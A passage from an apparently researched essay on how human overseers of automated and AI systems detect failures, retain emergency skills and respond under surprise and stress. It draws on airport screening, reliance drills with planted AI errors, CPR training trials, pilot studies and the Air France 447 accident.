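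Screeners at that airport caught 88% of the artificial threats. Riz à Porta and colleagues think this probably overstates how many real ones they would catch, since unrealistic images should be easier to spot. The scores may still rank screeners fairly, because those who score well also do well on a certification test. But an airport that used 88% in its safety case as the chance of stopping a real bomb would be making the kind of assumption that Boeing made about pilots.

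It is less clear whether the planted images improve the detection of real threats. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rates rose at airports that adopted the system compared with those that had not, but authorities keep the performance data secret. CREST's *What Improves People's Ability to Detect Rare Targets* questions whether the images look real enough to make screeners expect more threats. Planting images may also increase false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier series of seven experiments in which only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and these bursts also made people flag more harmless bags. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting test cases gave no better sensitivity than having two people read each scan.

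### Meeting failures in training

Planted threats address rarity, and trainers can address complacency by letting people experience the automation's failures before they have to rely on it. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tested this in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* with 24 volunteers who ran a simulated life-support system using software that diagnosed faults. All of them heard that the software could be wrong, but only half saw it give a wrong diagnosis during training. The researchers then measured how much of the relevant information each volunteer looked up before accepting a diagnosis.

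Volunteers who had met a failure in training checked the software's diagnoses more than those who had only been warned, which is evidence that rehearsal works better than instruction. When the software later gave everyone a wrong diagnosis, the volunteers who followed it tended to be those who had checked least. The training clearly increased checking, but the experiment had too few people (24) and too few false diagnoses to reliably estimate how many more errors trained overseers would catch at work, especially months after training.

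### Reliance drills

Hunter and colleagues propose doing something similar with AI advice in people's actual jobs. In a "reliance drill", an investigator secretly makes an AI system give bad advice, by editing its answers or instructing it to mislead, and sees whether the user notices. They model the drill on the fake scam emails that many companies send to their own staff. The investigator chooses an error that is important but not obvious, assesses the risk, runs the drill, checks for harm, and then helps users who missed the error, starting with a simple warning.

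The main example is a doctor who uses AI to draft replies to patients. In about one email in 1,000, the system would insert a small but significant medical error. If the doctor tried to send that email, the software would block it and alert the doctor to the error.

Nobody has yet shown that these drills work. Hunter and colleagues outlined but did not run a trial in which at least 150 medical students would answer difficult questions without AI, with AI, or with AI and one or two planted errors followed by feedback. The trial would test whether the drill made students less likely to follow bad advice and whether it also made them reject good advice.

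The drill also has to trade usefulness against safety. At one planted error in 1,000 emails, a doctor who sends 50 a day would see about one a month. If the doctor caught nine of the 12 in a year, the true catch rate could be anywhere from 43% to 95%, so the drill could assess a whole hospital but could not reliably assess one doctor. So few errors would also do little to change what the doctor expects. Becker and colleagues planted a target in one of every six displays, while the radiologists in the mammography study, who saw planted cases only occasionally, still missed 30% of cancers. Planting more errors would give better measurements and more practice, but it would also put more bad advice into real work.

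The danger to real cases depends on whether someone can stop the planted error in time. The mammography study offers a good precedent because its planted scans had invented names, no patient was waiting for the results, and the researchers kept the scans out of official reporting. A false AI diagnosis of a real patient in an emergency is riskier, so Hunter and colleagues would let some doctors suspend the drills. They rule out live drills for nuclear command and control and accept a less realistic training environment instead.

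Staff may also resent drills designed to trick them. Hunter and colleagues worry that workers will become anxious, turn to AI tools their employer can't monitor, or stop trusting correct advice. They recommend explaining each drill's purpose afterward and watching morale. Neither measure would show how often staff overrule the AI when it is correct, so an employer would have to track that separately.

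A failed drill is also ambiguous. Hunter and colleagues call someone over-reliant only if they follow AI advice on a problem they would have solved better alone. A doctor who misses a planted error may have trusted the AI too much and need practice at checking, or may not have known the right answer and need medical training. The employer cannot tell which unless it also tests the doctor without AI.

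## How emergency skills fade, and how often they need practice

An overseer who notices a failure still has to remember what to do about it, perhaps years after learning how, and the skill fades in the meantime. Psychologists have studied this skill decay since the early twentieth century, usually by training people on a task, waiting a while and then testing them again. If an organisation knows how fast a skill fades, it can work out how often its overseers need to practise.

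### How much people lose

In *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998) pooled 178 results from this research. The studies scored their tasks in different ways, so the team converted each loss into standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread around the average. Someone who finishes training with an average score and then loses one standard deviation would fall from about 50th to about 84th out of 100, measured against the group's scores at the end of training.

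The average loss was 0.95 standard deviations. After more than a year it was 1.27, though that figure rests on only three results. But losses did not grow steadily with time. They averaged 1.01 after gaps of one to seven days, 1.52 in the second week, 0.65 after one to three months and 1.03 after six months to a year. People don't regain skills by waiting, so the studies that tested after a week probably used different tasks from those that tested after two months.

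Performance fell by 0.75 standard deviations on physical tasks, which call for strength or coordination, and by 1.15 on cognitive tasks such as problem solving and decision making. Accuracy fell by 1.00 and speed by only 0.32. The loss was 2.07 when test conditions differed from training and 0.94 when they were similar, but only four results covered different conditions. Most of this is worrying for overseers, whose work consists largely of understanding a fault and making the right decision about it, often in conditions very different from a classroom.

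*Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel and Ackerman, 2025), a much larger analysis, combined 1,344 results from 457 reports on skills that involve physical movement. It estimated that accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations a month and speed by 0.06. Half of the accuracy people had gained from training was lost after about 6.5 months, and half of the gain in speed after 13. On tests that scored speed and accuracy together, half of the gain was lost after 11 months.

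The paper grew out of Tatel's (2023) dissertation, *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, which gives the estimates for longer gaps. The table shows the loss in standard deviations and, in brackets, the share of the original gain that remains.

| Months without use | Accuracy | Speed | Speed and accuracy together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.48 (68%) | 0.33 (83%) | 0.77 (69%) |
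| 6 | 0.72 (52%) | 0.52 (72%) | 0.96 (61%) |
| 12 | 1.18 (20%) | 0.90 (52%) | 1.33 (46%) |
| 24 | 2.12 (none) | 1.66 (12%) | 2.07 (16%) |

The bottom rows are less reliable than the top ones because nearly half of the gaps in these studies were shorter than a week, and only 14 of 493 were longer than a year. Tatel fitted a straight line which predicts that by 24 months people lose more accuracy than they gained in training, so the real curve presumably flattens out. The length of the gap explained only about 14% of the variation in accuracy losses between studies. An average curve is therefore a poor guide to any particular skill, and an organisation that depends on one should test its own people.

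Tatel also repeated the 1998 analysis using only studies of movement skills from the same period. Accuracy fell by 0.13 standard deviations over the first week, compared with 1.01 in the 1998 analysis. The two analyses drew on different databases, but the difference fits the idea that people forget knowledge sooner than movement skills.

### What makes a skill fade faster

Trainers can slow the loss by having people keep practising after they first get a task right, which psychologists call overlearning. If a trainee needs ten attempts to perform the task without error, five more are 50% overlearning. Arthur and colleagues cite a study in which people who had overlearned how to take apart and reassemble an M60 machine gun forgot less of the procedure. An emergency course that ends when the trainee first succeeds provides no overlearning.

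Earlier reviewers thought overlearning, or practice beyond the point of mastery, was the most important influence on how long a skill lasts. Arthur and colleagues found only a weak effect, but just 30 of their results reported the amount of overlearning, and the amounts were all fairly similar. These data are too limited to overturn the older view.

Tatel found that accuracy faded more slowly when people had even infrequent chances to perform the task during the gap. It also faded more slowly for real-world tasks, such as medical procedures, than for artificial laboratory tasks, so laboratory results may make the problem look worse than it is.

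The evidence is mixed on whether people forget procedures with a fixed sequence of steps, such as a preflight check, sooner than continuous tasks such as steering, as psychologists have long believed. Another pooled analysis, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, found that they do, and that losses were greater when a task demanded more thinking. Arthur and colleagues found the reverse, probably because most of their continuous tasks were cognitive. In Tatel's data, fixed sequences faded faster when tests scored speed and accuracy together, but not when they scored accuracy alone, and complex tasks held up better than simple ones. Counting the steps in a procedure is therefore not a reliable way to decide how often people should rehearse it.

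### Pilots who fly every week

Airline pilots are a test case for Bainbridge's warning that people lose skills while a machine does the work. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, including 623 in the past year. All had learned to fly and navigate by hand, but only two ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that tells the pilot how to steer) switched off. None still practised navigating by radio beacon without the flight computer.

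The pilots had kept most of their manual flying skill. When they flew an arrival without either aid, they went off course on one of 48 assigned courses and strayed more than 300 feet from five of 48 assigned altitudes. With the autopilot on, they stayed on every course and strayed from one altitude, but differences that small could be due to chance.

Navigation was much worse. Nearly all of the pilots could tune a beacon and fly to it, so they hadn't forgotten how to work the equipment, but they struggled to keep track of where they were and what came next. Seven of the 16 were off by two nautical miles or more in identifying the point where a pilot who can't see the runway must give up the landing. Three went below the minimum safe altitude for the approach, and six then failed to fly the published heading away from the airport. Only one pilot completed the exercise without any of the navigation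 errors that Casner and colleagues described.

Nobody had tested these pilots when their skills were fresh, so the study can't measure how much each had lost. A 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer provides some of the missing evidence. They trained pilots, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. Casner and colleagues report that the pilots kept their skill at controlling the aircraft but were significantly worse at recalling procedures and recognising abnormal situations.

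Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots every couple of minutes what they were thinking about. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors. Following along attentively while the computer navigates may be a kind of practice that maintains the skill. But weaker navigators might instead just be more prone to mind-wandering, and with 16 pilots it is hard to tell. Either way, hours on duty are a bad measure of readiness to take over.

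### A trial of practice intervals

The best direct evidence on how often to practise comes from cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), in which a rescuer pumps the chest of someone whose heart has stopped. In *Optimal Training Frequency for Acquisition and Retention of High-Quality CPR Skills*, Anderson and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned hospital staff to practise every one, three, six or twelve months. According to the trial's registration, the staff were nurses at one hospital, Health Sciences North.

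In each session a nurse did two minutes of chest compressions on a manikin, with a screen showing how well they were doing and a coach talking them through it. They had up to three attempts to reach a standard that the researchers called excellent. At least 90% of the compressions had to be 50 to 60 millimetres deep, at a rate of 100 to 120 a minute, with the chest fully released each time. After a year, the researchers tested all 167 nurses:

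- 58% of those who had practised monthly reached the standard.
- 26% of those who had practised every three months did.
- 21% of those who had practised every six months did.
- 15% of those who had practised once a year did.

Nurses who practiced monthly clearly did better than those on any other schedule. But with only roughly 40 nurses in each group, the differences between the other three schedules could easily be due to chance. A hospital that moved from yearly to quarterly sessions because of this trial might gain very little.

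The monthly group also practised far more in total, and more recently before the test. The trial therefore shows that a monthly programme works better, but not how much of the benefit came from spacing the sessions. Research on nursing students also found a benefit from monthly practice. According to Maureen Shawn Kennedy of the American Journal of Nursing, students who practised briefly each month had improved after a year, while those who had only the initial course had got worse after three months.

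Even with monthly coaching, 42% of the nurses did not meet the CPR standard. The standard was strict, and compressions that miss it may still help a patient. But CPR is one of the simplest emergency skills, and an overseer who has to diagnose a fault before acting needs to retain much more.

### Working out an interval

Suppose that people lose half of a skill in six months, close to the figure for accuracy, and that the loss is exponential, which means that the same fraction of whatever remains disappears each month. Then:

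share left = 0.5^(months since practice ÷ 6)

To find how long someone can go before falling to 80%, set the share to 0.8 and solve for the months:

interval = 6 × log(0.8) ÷ log(0.5) ≈ 1.9 months

Overseers need to practise about every two months. Keeping 90% of their skill would take a session roughly every four weeks. With one session a year, they would be down to 25% just before the next one, and with one every two years, to 6%.

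How soon an overseer needs practice depends heavily on the shape of the curve. If the loss is linear and still reaches half at six months, the overseer drops to 80% after 2.4 months. Tatel's line for accuracy begins with an immediate drop and reaches 80% in about three weeks, while the line for speed takes nearly four months. Organisations can't choose sensibly between these intervals without measuring the skill they care about.

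The calculation also assumes that each session restores the skill completely and that the skill then fades as fast as before. Repeated practice is a form of overlearning, so later gaps between sessions could be longer, but three attempts on a manikin may not restore the skill fully. Retaining 80% of a skill also doesn't mean having an 80% chance of success. Someone trained well beyond what the emergency demands can lose a fifth of their skill and still cope, while someone who barely passed the course has no margin for any loss.

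### What the rules require

Airlines come closest to these intervals. Under the standard US rule, 14 CFR 121.441, a captain must pass a proficiency check or complete an approved simulator course about every six months, and other airline pilots must do one or the other every twelve. Regulators let some airlines run their own approved programmes on a different schedule. These sessions have to cover many manoeuvres, so a pilot may go much longer than six months without rehearsing a particular failure.

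Under 10 CFR 55.59 (reproduced by FindLaw), operators of US nuclear plants must complete a requalification programme lasting no more than 24 months, pass a comprehensive written examination and pass an annual operating test. The NRC renews a licence only if the operator has done all this, according to the official text on eCFR. Operators can practise many times within the 24-month training cycle, and only the annual test firmly limits how long they can go without showing that they can still do the job.

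The rules for resuscitation are looser, even though the evidence on it is better. Life-support certificates last two years, according to RQI Partners, a company that sells more frequent training. Kennedy wrote that most hospitals require only an annual review or demonstration. In the trial, 15% of the nurses on that schedule reached the standard. Tatel cites a study in which just 5% of medical students passed a test of first aid and basic life support two years after qualifying in those skills. In a leaflet promoting its own programme of quarterly practice, the American Heart Association calls the decay in skills under the traditional schedule unacceptable.

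The EU AI Act has much less on practice than any of these. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to understand a system's limits and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. Article 26 requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article sets an interval for refresher training or requires anyone to demonstrate an intervention, so an employer could arguably comply by sending its overseers on one course. The December 2027 start date covers uses such as recruitment, and the August 2028 date covers AI built into products already covered by EU safety law.

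### Checklists as a substitute for memory

An organisation can write down the procedures people forget and keep them within reach. Pilots have long used written procedures in emergencies, but surgical teams have usually relied on memory. Crises such as cardiac arrest and massive bleeding are common in large hospitals but can be rare for any one clinician.

In *Simulation-Based Trial of Surgical-Crisis Checklists*, Arriaga and colleagues (2013) put 17 operating-room teams from three hospitals through 106 simulated crises. Each team used a set of checklists in half of its crises and worked from memory in the other half. Teams missed 23% of the key life-saving steps when working from memory and 6% when using the checklists. Afterwards, 97% of the participants said they would want the checklist used if they were the patient, according to 2 Minute Medicine.

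Few training programmes can show an effect that large, and a checklist does not fade between emergencies. But Medical Xpress' *Checklists in operating rooms improve performance during crises* (2013) reports the researchers' caution that teams might not follow the steps as well in a real operating room. The simulated crises also suited checklists. They included a severe allergic reaction, an air bubble in the bloodstream and a stopped heart, according to NEJM Clinician. Each is a named emergency, so a team that had identified it could find the right page.

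A checklist is much less useful to people who don't yet know what is wrong, which was the difficulty on the 737 MAX. Casner and colleagues also studied this problem by giving their 16 pilots three instrument failures, after secretly disabling the system that would normally identify a failure and recommend a response.

The pilots said something was wrong in 47 of the 48 cases, but they had more trouble working out what it was. When the altimeter lagged, 13 of the 16 diagnosed the fault, but 12 had already followed the faulty reading more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When the heading indicator was wrong, only nine diagnosed it, although the cockpit had other heading indicators that worked. When a blockage made every airspeed reading false, all but one of the pilots slowed enough to set off the stall warning, and half of them set it off at least four times.

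Seven of the 16 pilots said they at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's regular training. They did no better on any of the three failures than the pilots who didn't. Casner and colleagues suggest that airlines may rehearse only a few familiar failures, which would leave pilots unprepared for others.

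## Startle, surprise and stress in the first minutes

Casner and colleagues' pilots misread their instruments in a simulator, where they were in no danger. In a real emergency, people have to diagnose the problem while frightened, often within a minute or two. Accident reports tend to attribute poor responses to "startle", but surprise and acute stress can also cause them.

### Three reactions to an emergency

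After a bang or a sudden lurch, a startled person blinks, their face and neck muscles tighten, and they stop what they are doing. In *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress*, Diarra, Marchitto and colleagues (2023) report that the reflex begins about 14 milliseconds after the event, before the person can work out what happened. Startle impairs basic movements for about three seconds and complex ones for up to ten, and its effects on thinking can last 30 to 60 seconds.

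The reaction soon fades if the person sees that there is no danger. If the danger is real, the reaction grows into acute stress. The body releases adrenaline, the heart and breathing speed up, and the person stays ready to fight or flee while the threat lasts.

Surprise comes from a mismatch with what a person expected. It is slower than startle, and either can occur without the other. Landman (2019), a doctoral thesis on how pilots handle both, gives the example of lightning striking an aircraft in a thunderstorm, which startles the pilots but is hardly unexpected. A subtle fault in the automation may surprise them without startling them. Surprise seems to be more common than startle, though most surprises in flight do no harm. Diarra and colleagues cite a count of pilots' incident reports from 1994 to 2013, in which 902 described surprise and 134 described startle.

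The right training depends on whether startle or surprise causes most of the harm. For startle, trainers should teach people to calm down or get them used to shocks, while for surprise, people need practice at making sense of baffling situations. Landman's project began with a title about inducing startle in flight crews, but its focus later moved to surprise.

### How a broken expectation leads to confusion

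The reason for that change is a model of how people respond to the unexpected. *Dealing With Unexpected Events on the Flight Deck* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017) builds the model from earlier research and illustrates it with real accidents.

1. A person understands the situation through a "frame", a body of learned knowledge about situations of that kind. A pilot's frame for normal cruising flight includes which readings to expect, what they mean and what to do about them.
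2. Something happens that doesn't fit the frame, which causes surprise. If the person immediately sees it as a threat, they are probably startled too, and stress follows. A threat that builds slowly can cause stress and surprise without startle.
3. The person looks for an explanation. Sometimes a small adjustment to the frame is enough. At other times they have to replace it, which the model calls reframing. This takes deliberate reasoning.
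4. Stress interferes with that reasoning.
5. If the person finds a frame that fits, events make sense again and they can choose the right response. If not, they stay confused or settle on a wrong frame and act on it.

In this account, the confusion comes from the mismatch, not from stress itself. A calm person with the wrong frame is also confused, but stress makes it harder to find a better one. Landman adds that tiredness, gaps in knowledge and badly designed displays can have the same effect.

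The model also explains how someone can know a procedure well and still not use it. People recall a procedure as part of the frame it belongs to, so a pilot who doesn't realise that the aircraft has stalled has no reason to think of the stall procedure. If this is right, people should do worse at even a task they have just practised when it comes up without warning.

### What stress does to attention and memory

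People can direct their attention deliberately, as when a pilot scans the instruments in a set order, or have it caught by something like a flashing light. Landman describes a theory in which stress weakens deliberate attention and strengthens the involuntary kind, so a stressed person finds it harder to follow a plan or analyse a problem and is more easily distracted by whatever is loudest or brightest. Stress also takes up some of working memory, the small store that holds information while a person is using it. Someone comparing three airspeed readings and trying to remember what each would imply needs both deliberate attention and working memory.

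Trainers often sum up the effects of stress with a curve shaped like an upside-down U, in which performance improves with arousal up to a point and then declines. The evidence for this curve is weak. It goes back to a 1908 experiment in which Robert Yerkes and John Dodson gave mice an electric shock for entering the wrong one of two boxes. The mice learned fastest with moderate shocks when the boxes were hard to tell apart, but when the difference was obvious, they learned faster as the shocks grew stronger. The experiment measured how quickly mice learned something new, not how well people under stress use a skill they already have. The curve can also fit almost any result, because a researcher who hasn't said in advance where the peak lies can put an improvement on the upward slope and a decline on the downward one.

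Peng, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity*, suggest that minor faults sometimes improved trainee pilots' focus, perhaps because of moderate arousal, but the averages from one of their two experiments show neither the extra arousal nor the benefit. In that experiment, 25 trainees flew a twin-engine simulator three times, with no fault, with a failed display and with a failed engine. An index of how far they strayed from their assigned heading, altitude and speed averaged 0.040 both with no fault and with the failed display, and heart rate and anxiety hardly differed between those two flights.

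The engine failure raised the error index nearly fivefold, to 0.194. Average heart rate rose from about 85 to 91 beats a minute, and anxiety scores rose from 32 to 41. In the other experiment, 27 trainees flew a single-engine simulator of a type they knew well. Their error index was only slightly higher after a stall (0.073) than after a failed display (0.064), and their heart rate and anxiety did not clearly differ.

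Peng and colleagues conclude that familiarity protects people from the effects of an urgent event, but familiarity is only one possible reason for the gap, because the two experiments used different trainees, aircraft, flight tasks and emergencies. The error index is also an imperfect measure of the trainee's performance, because a stall or a failed engine pushes an aircraft off its assigned speed and height whoever is flying.

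### Expected and unexpected stalls

A cleaner test compares the same people in the same emergency, with and without warning. *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017) reports such a test with 20 airline pilots, who averaged nearly 7,000 flying hours each. The emergency was a stall, in which the wings meet the air at such a steep angle that they lose lift. The pilot has to push the nose down to recover.

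The pilots first heard a briefing on the recovery procedure and practised getting out of eight dangerous situations, including four stalls. Each pilot then faced the same stall twice, once with warning and once without, and half of them had the surprise first. Before the expected stall, the researchers told the pilots that it would happen as they crossed a landmark. To set up the surprise, they had told the pilots that the second half of the session was about illusions of movement. They asked each pilot to start a climb at the landmark and pay attention to how it felt. Just before the landmark, they asked the pilot to rate their motion sickness on a scale beside the throttles, and the stall began while the pilot was looking at the scale.

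The table shows how many of the 20 pilots carried out each part of the procedure.

| Part of the procedure | Expected stall | Surprise stall |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off the automatic throttle before moving the controls | 11 | 6 |
| Push the nose down before making large corrections to the sides | 16 | 6 |
| Push down soon enough, and for long enough, to avoid further stall warnings | 10 | 5 |
| Use the trim to help push the nose down | 9 | 3 |

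Across all four parts, the pilots met 46 of 80 requirements when they expected the stall and 20 when they didn't. No pilot did better when surprised. They had practised the procedure that same day, so forgetting can't explain the drop.

Extra stress does not seem to explain the difference either. The pilots rated their surprise at 8.4 out of 10 for the unexpected stall and 1.4 for the expected one, but their anxiety did not differ significantly, and their hearts sped up by about 14 beats a minute both times. They did report more startle in the unexpected stall (4.3 against 1.2), so startle may have contributed. They also took about four seconds to respond instead of two, but some of that delay must come from having to look up, because the trick with the sickness scale had taken their eyes off the instruments.

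Surprise made the pilots' recoveries worse, but they all recovered safely both times. Their recoveries were far from perfect even when they knew what was coming, and Landman and colleagues acknowledge that pilots trained to full proficiency might have withstood the surprise better.

A newer study seems at first to suggest the opposite. Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026), in *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, had 26 professional pilots each make eight short flights alone in a simulated light aircraft. Two were uneventful. The others included an engine failure, a lightning flash, a false stall warning and a heavy piece of cargo sliding towards the tail. During the flights, the pilots listened to numbers over a headset and clicked a button once for an odd number and twice for an even one. After each flight, they filled in questionnaires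 that scored their startle and surprise from 1 to 5.

Pilots' answers were 49 milliseconds slower for each extra point of startle they reported, so the gap between the least and the most startled pilot would be about a fifth of a second. Surprise had no clear effect once the researchers allowed for startle and for differences between pilots and flights. Neither reaction had a clear effect on accuracy. Coping with the emergency itself seems to have slowed pilots more than being startled by it, since the engine failure added about a quarter of a second to their answers compared with a normal takeoff, whatever their ratings.

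The two studies measured different things. Clicking a button for odd and even numbers measures a pilot's spare mental capacity in the first 28 seconds, but not whether the pilot understands the emergency or picks the right procedure. Chen and colleagues also suspect that their events were too simple to require much reframing. Startle could cause a small, brief loss of speed while holding the wrong frame causes a larger loss, and a real accident can involve both.

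### Air France 447

Air France flight 447 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the night of 31 May 2009 with 228 people on board. France's air accident investigators, the BEA, reconstructed the flight from its recorders, which search teams recovered from the Atlantic seabed in May 2011.

At about 2:00 a.m. the captain left the cockpit to rest, as planned. The two co-pilots were cruising at 35,000 feet towards a belt of tropical storms. The co-pilot flying, in the right-hand seat, had 2,936 flying hours, and his colleague on the left had 6,547.

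At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected because ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The flying pilot said "I have the controls". The aircraft rolled to the right, and he corrected with large stick movements while pulling the nose up. A stall warning sounded briefly. Within about ten seconds the nose was 11 degrees up, far too steep at that height.

At 2:10:16 his colleague said "we've lost the speeds" and began reading out the messages on the warning display, none of which mentioned unreliable airspeed. He then noticed that they were climbing and told the flying pilot several times to descend. The flying pilot lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb. By 2:10:36 the left airspeed display was working again and showed that they had lost about 50 knots.

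At 2:10:51 the stall warning started again, and this time lasted 54 seconds. The flying pilot set full power and pulled the nose up. Neither co-pilot mentioned the warning. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet, then started to fall. At 2:11:37 the pilot on the left took over the controls, and the flying pilot took them back almost at once without saying so.

The captain returned at about 2:11:42. Within seconds all the recorded airspeeds had become invalid and the stall warning had stopped, although the stall was now much worse and the aircraft was dropping at about 10,000 feet a minute. About half a minute later the flying pilot correctly pushed the nose down, but the airspeeds then became valid again and the stall warning came back. At 2:13:32 he said they were about to reach 10,000 feet. The recording ended at 2:14:28, four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot had disconnected,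 and everyone on board died.

The BEA thinks startle, emotional shock and a lack of practice at flying by hand at high altitude can explain the flying pilot's first, excessive movements. It found it harder to explain why he kept the nose up. He may have been absorbed in levelling the wings, or acting on an earlier wish to climb above the clouds.

The investigators also think he may have believed the aircraft was flying too fast. The warning display gave a maximum speed but no minimum. The air was noisy, and he may have mistaken the shaking that comes with a stall for a sign of high speed. About 50 seconds into the long stall warning, he said he had the impression that they "have speed", pulled the power back and tried to extend the brakes on the wings. In the model's terms, he had lost the frame of a normal cruise and may have found a wrong one, in which the stall warning made no sense. These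 are inferences from a dead pilot's words and control movements, and the BEA mostly says what "may" have happened.

Noise probably played a part. In the 46 seconds between the autopilot disconnecting and the long stall warning, an alert for leaving the assigned altitude sounded for 34 seconds. One of the pilots pressed a lit caution button, but the unlit button next to it would have silenced the alert. The BEA suggests that the pilot may have pressed the caution button by reflex because it was lit.

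The captain was like an incident responder who arrives without having followed events. The aircraft was near the height at which he had left it, alarms were starting and stopping, and his two colleagues told him that they had lost control and "tried everything". He would have had to question them about the previous 90 seconds to work out what was wrong, and there was no time.

Both co-pilots had rehearsed the loss of reliable airspeed in a simulator, the flying pilot four months before the accident and his colleague six. Neither called for the procedure when the real failure occurred. The BEA notes that the exercise had produced no messages on the warning display, whereas the real failure produced many. Pilots also practised the emergency manoeuvre at low altitude, which may have led them to think it was for avoiding the ground. Repeating the same exercise more often would not have removed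 those differences.

It would also be wrong to blame an unusually weak crew. The BEA examined other flights that had lost their airspeed readings while cruising and found that crews generally did not use the emergency manoeuvre, and that almost all those who heard a stall warning thought it irrelevant. The aircraft's safety case assumed that pilots would recognise an approaching stall and respond within a few seconds, even though they might meet one only a few times in a career.

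### Practising under pressure

If stress makes it harder to think, people may cope better after practising while stressed. One established method, stress inoculation training, began as a treatment for anxiety. Trainees learn how stress affects them, then learn ways to cope, and finally practise under increasing pressure. ARI, the US Army's research institute for the behavioural sciences, noted in the 1990s that individual studies of stress training often conflict. Saunders, Driskell and colleagues (1996), in *The Effect of Stress Inoculation Training on Anxiety and Performance*, therefore pooled 37 studies with 1,837 participants and found that the training reduced anxiety and improved performance under stress. Because the training has three parts, we can't tell from the overall result how much the practice contributed.

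An organisation can't predict which kind of stress its overseers will face, so the benefit of stress training has to carry over from one kind to another. Driskell, Johnston and Salas tested this in *Does Stress Training Generalize to Novel Settings?* (2001). They trained people to cope with either noise or time pressure on a laboratory task, then tested them under the other kind of stress or on a new task. The benefit carried over in both cases. This is encouraging, though noise and time pressure are not much like the stress of being in a falling aircraft.

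Police firearms training comes closer to real danger. In *Training with Anxiety* (2011), Nieuwenhuys and Oudejans had 27 police officers shoot at an opponent who sometimes shot back with coloured soap cartridges. Before training, all the officers shot less accurately when the opponent returned fire. One group then practised against an opponent who shot back, and the other against one who didn't. Afterwards, return fire no longer made the first group less accurate, but it affected the second group as much as before. The difference remained four months later, a longer follow-up than most such studies have.

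Other experiments have also found that pressure training improves performance. When researchers pooled studies from fields such as sport and law enforcement, the average benefit was about 0.67 standard deviations after they removed one outlying result. A benefit of that size would lift an average performer above roughly three-quarters of those who trained without pressure. It helped both novices and experienced people. But researchers still need to find out how long the benefit lasts and whether it carries over to real events.

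These results are good evidence that practice can protect a skill from stress, but they provide less evidence about surprise. The police officers knew who the opponent was, that he might shoot and what they had to do, whereas the crew of flight 447 first had to realise that they were in a stall. Pressure training addresses the fourth step of the model, in which stress interferes with reasoning. People also need to practise the reasoning itself, and Landman and colleagues recommend varied and unpredictable scenarios for this.

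Pressure may also distort how trainees judge their practice sessions. In Nashville, trainee emergency call-takers practise on an AI system that plays distressed callers and marks each call against the official protocols. Chen and Ma studied 1,120 of these sessions in *Empowering 9-1-1 Calltaking Training with Generative AI* (2026). Recordings and logs showed that 28% of the system errors trainees reported were the trainees' own mistakes. One trainee complained of getting no credit for verifying an address, but had only asked for it and moved on. Trainees blamed the system more often on harder calls (a correlation of 0.75).

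Chen and Ma attribute this to stress but did not measure it. Harder calls also have more requirements to miss, and the trainee with the address may not have known the difference between asking and verifying. Whatever the cause, the finding is a good reason to record exercises and have an expert check complaints, because a trainer who believed every complaint would make the exercise easier. The way trainers give feedback may matter too. The share of trainees who finished the hardest sessions rose from 76% to 89% after the system began pointing out what they had done well alongside their mistakes.

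### Whether practice needs real fear

In *Startle Response*, an article for fellow pilots, Albright argues that simulators are useless against startle for many pilots because they know that "there is no real risk". Researchers partly agree. Landman writes that simulators can't reproduce the startle and surprise of a real emergency, because pilots expect something to go wrong and it would be unethical to make them believe they were in danger. Chen and colleagues also think their pilots were less startled than they would have been in a real aircraft.

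Practice may not need to be as frightening as the event. Oudejans and Pijpers tested this in *Training with Mild Anxiety May Prevent Choking Under Higher Levels of Anxiety* (2010). They had people practise throwing darts on an indoor climbing wall, some near the ground and others high enough to make them mildly anxious. A later test made everyone more anxious than either group had been in practice. Those who had practised near the ground threw worse than usual, but the others did not. The experiment doesn't show whether practising with mild anxiety also prepares people for terror, and testing that would be unethical.

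The objection also applies less to surprise than to fear. The pilots in the stall experiment knew they were safe, yet they reported strong surprise and left out much of a procedure they had just practised. A simulator can therefore reproduce the effects of surprise well enough for people to work on them.

How much the missing fear matters also depends on the job. A flight safety officer at Wallops is not on board the rocket, so the pressure comes from having only seconds to decide and from knowing the consequences of a wrong decision. An exercise can copy the time limit exactly but not the consequences. Chen and colleagues suggest, though, that researchers could make simulations more stressful by having coworkers watch or by grading the result, and an employer could do the same in a drill.

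## Deciding as a team to step in

On flight 447, one co-pilot noticed that the aircraft was climbing and told the other to descend, but the climb continued. Many overseers work in teams, where one person's knowledge helps only if the team acts on it.

Sometimes nobody acts because nobody is sure who has the authority. A junior team member may also see a fault but doubt their own judgement because a senior colleague seems unconcerned, or assume that someone else is already dealing with it. Suppose an overseer working alone would report a strange reading 90% of the time, but each of three overseers sharing a display would report it only half the time because the others can see it too. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 87.5%, slightly lower than for one overseer alone. A safety case that treated them as three separate 90% checks would put the chance at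 99.9%. Adding people can therefore make a plan look much safer than it is.

### The stopping threshold

People may also hesitate because a needless stop would cost them personally. Whether a stop is worthwhile depends on how likely a failure is and how much each kind of mistake costs. Let p be the probability that the system is failing, C the cost of a needless stop, and L the loss from a failure that nobody stops. Stopping has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, because the stop is needless with probability 1 − p. Letting the system run has an expected cost of p × L. Stopping is therefore cheaper when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to:

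stop when p > C ÷ (C + L)

The rule assumes that stopping prevents the whole loss. An overseer who must first find a supervisor and ask permission may act too late to prevent all of it, which makes stopping less worthwhile.

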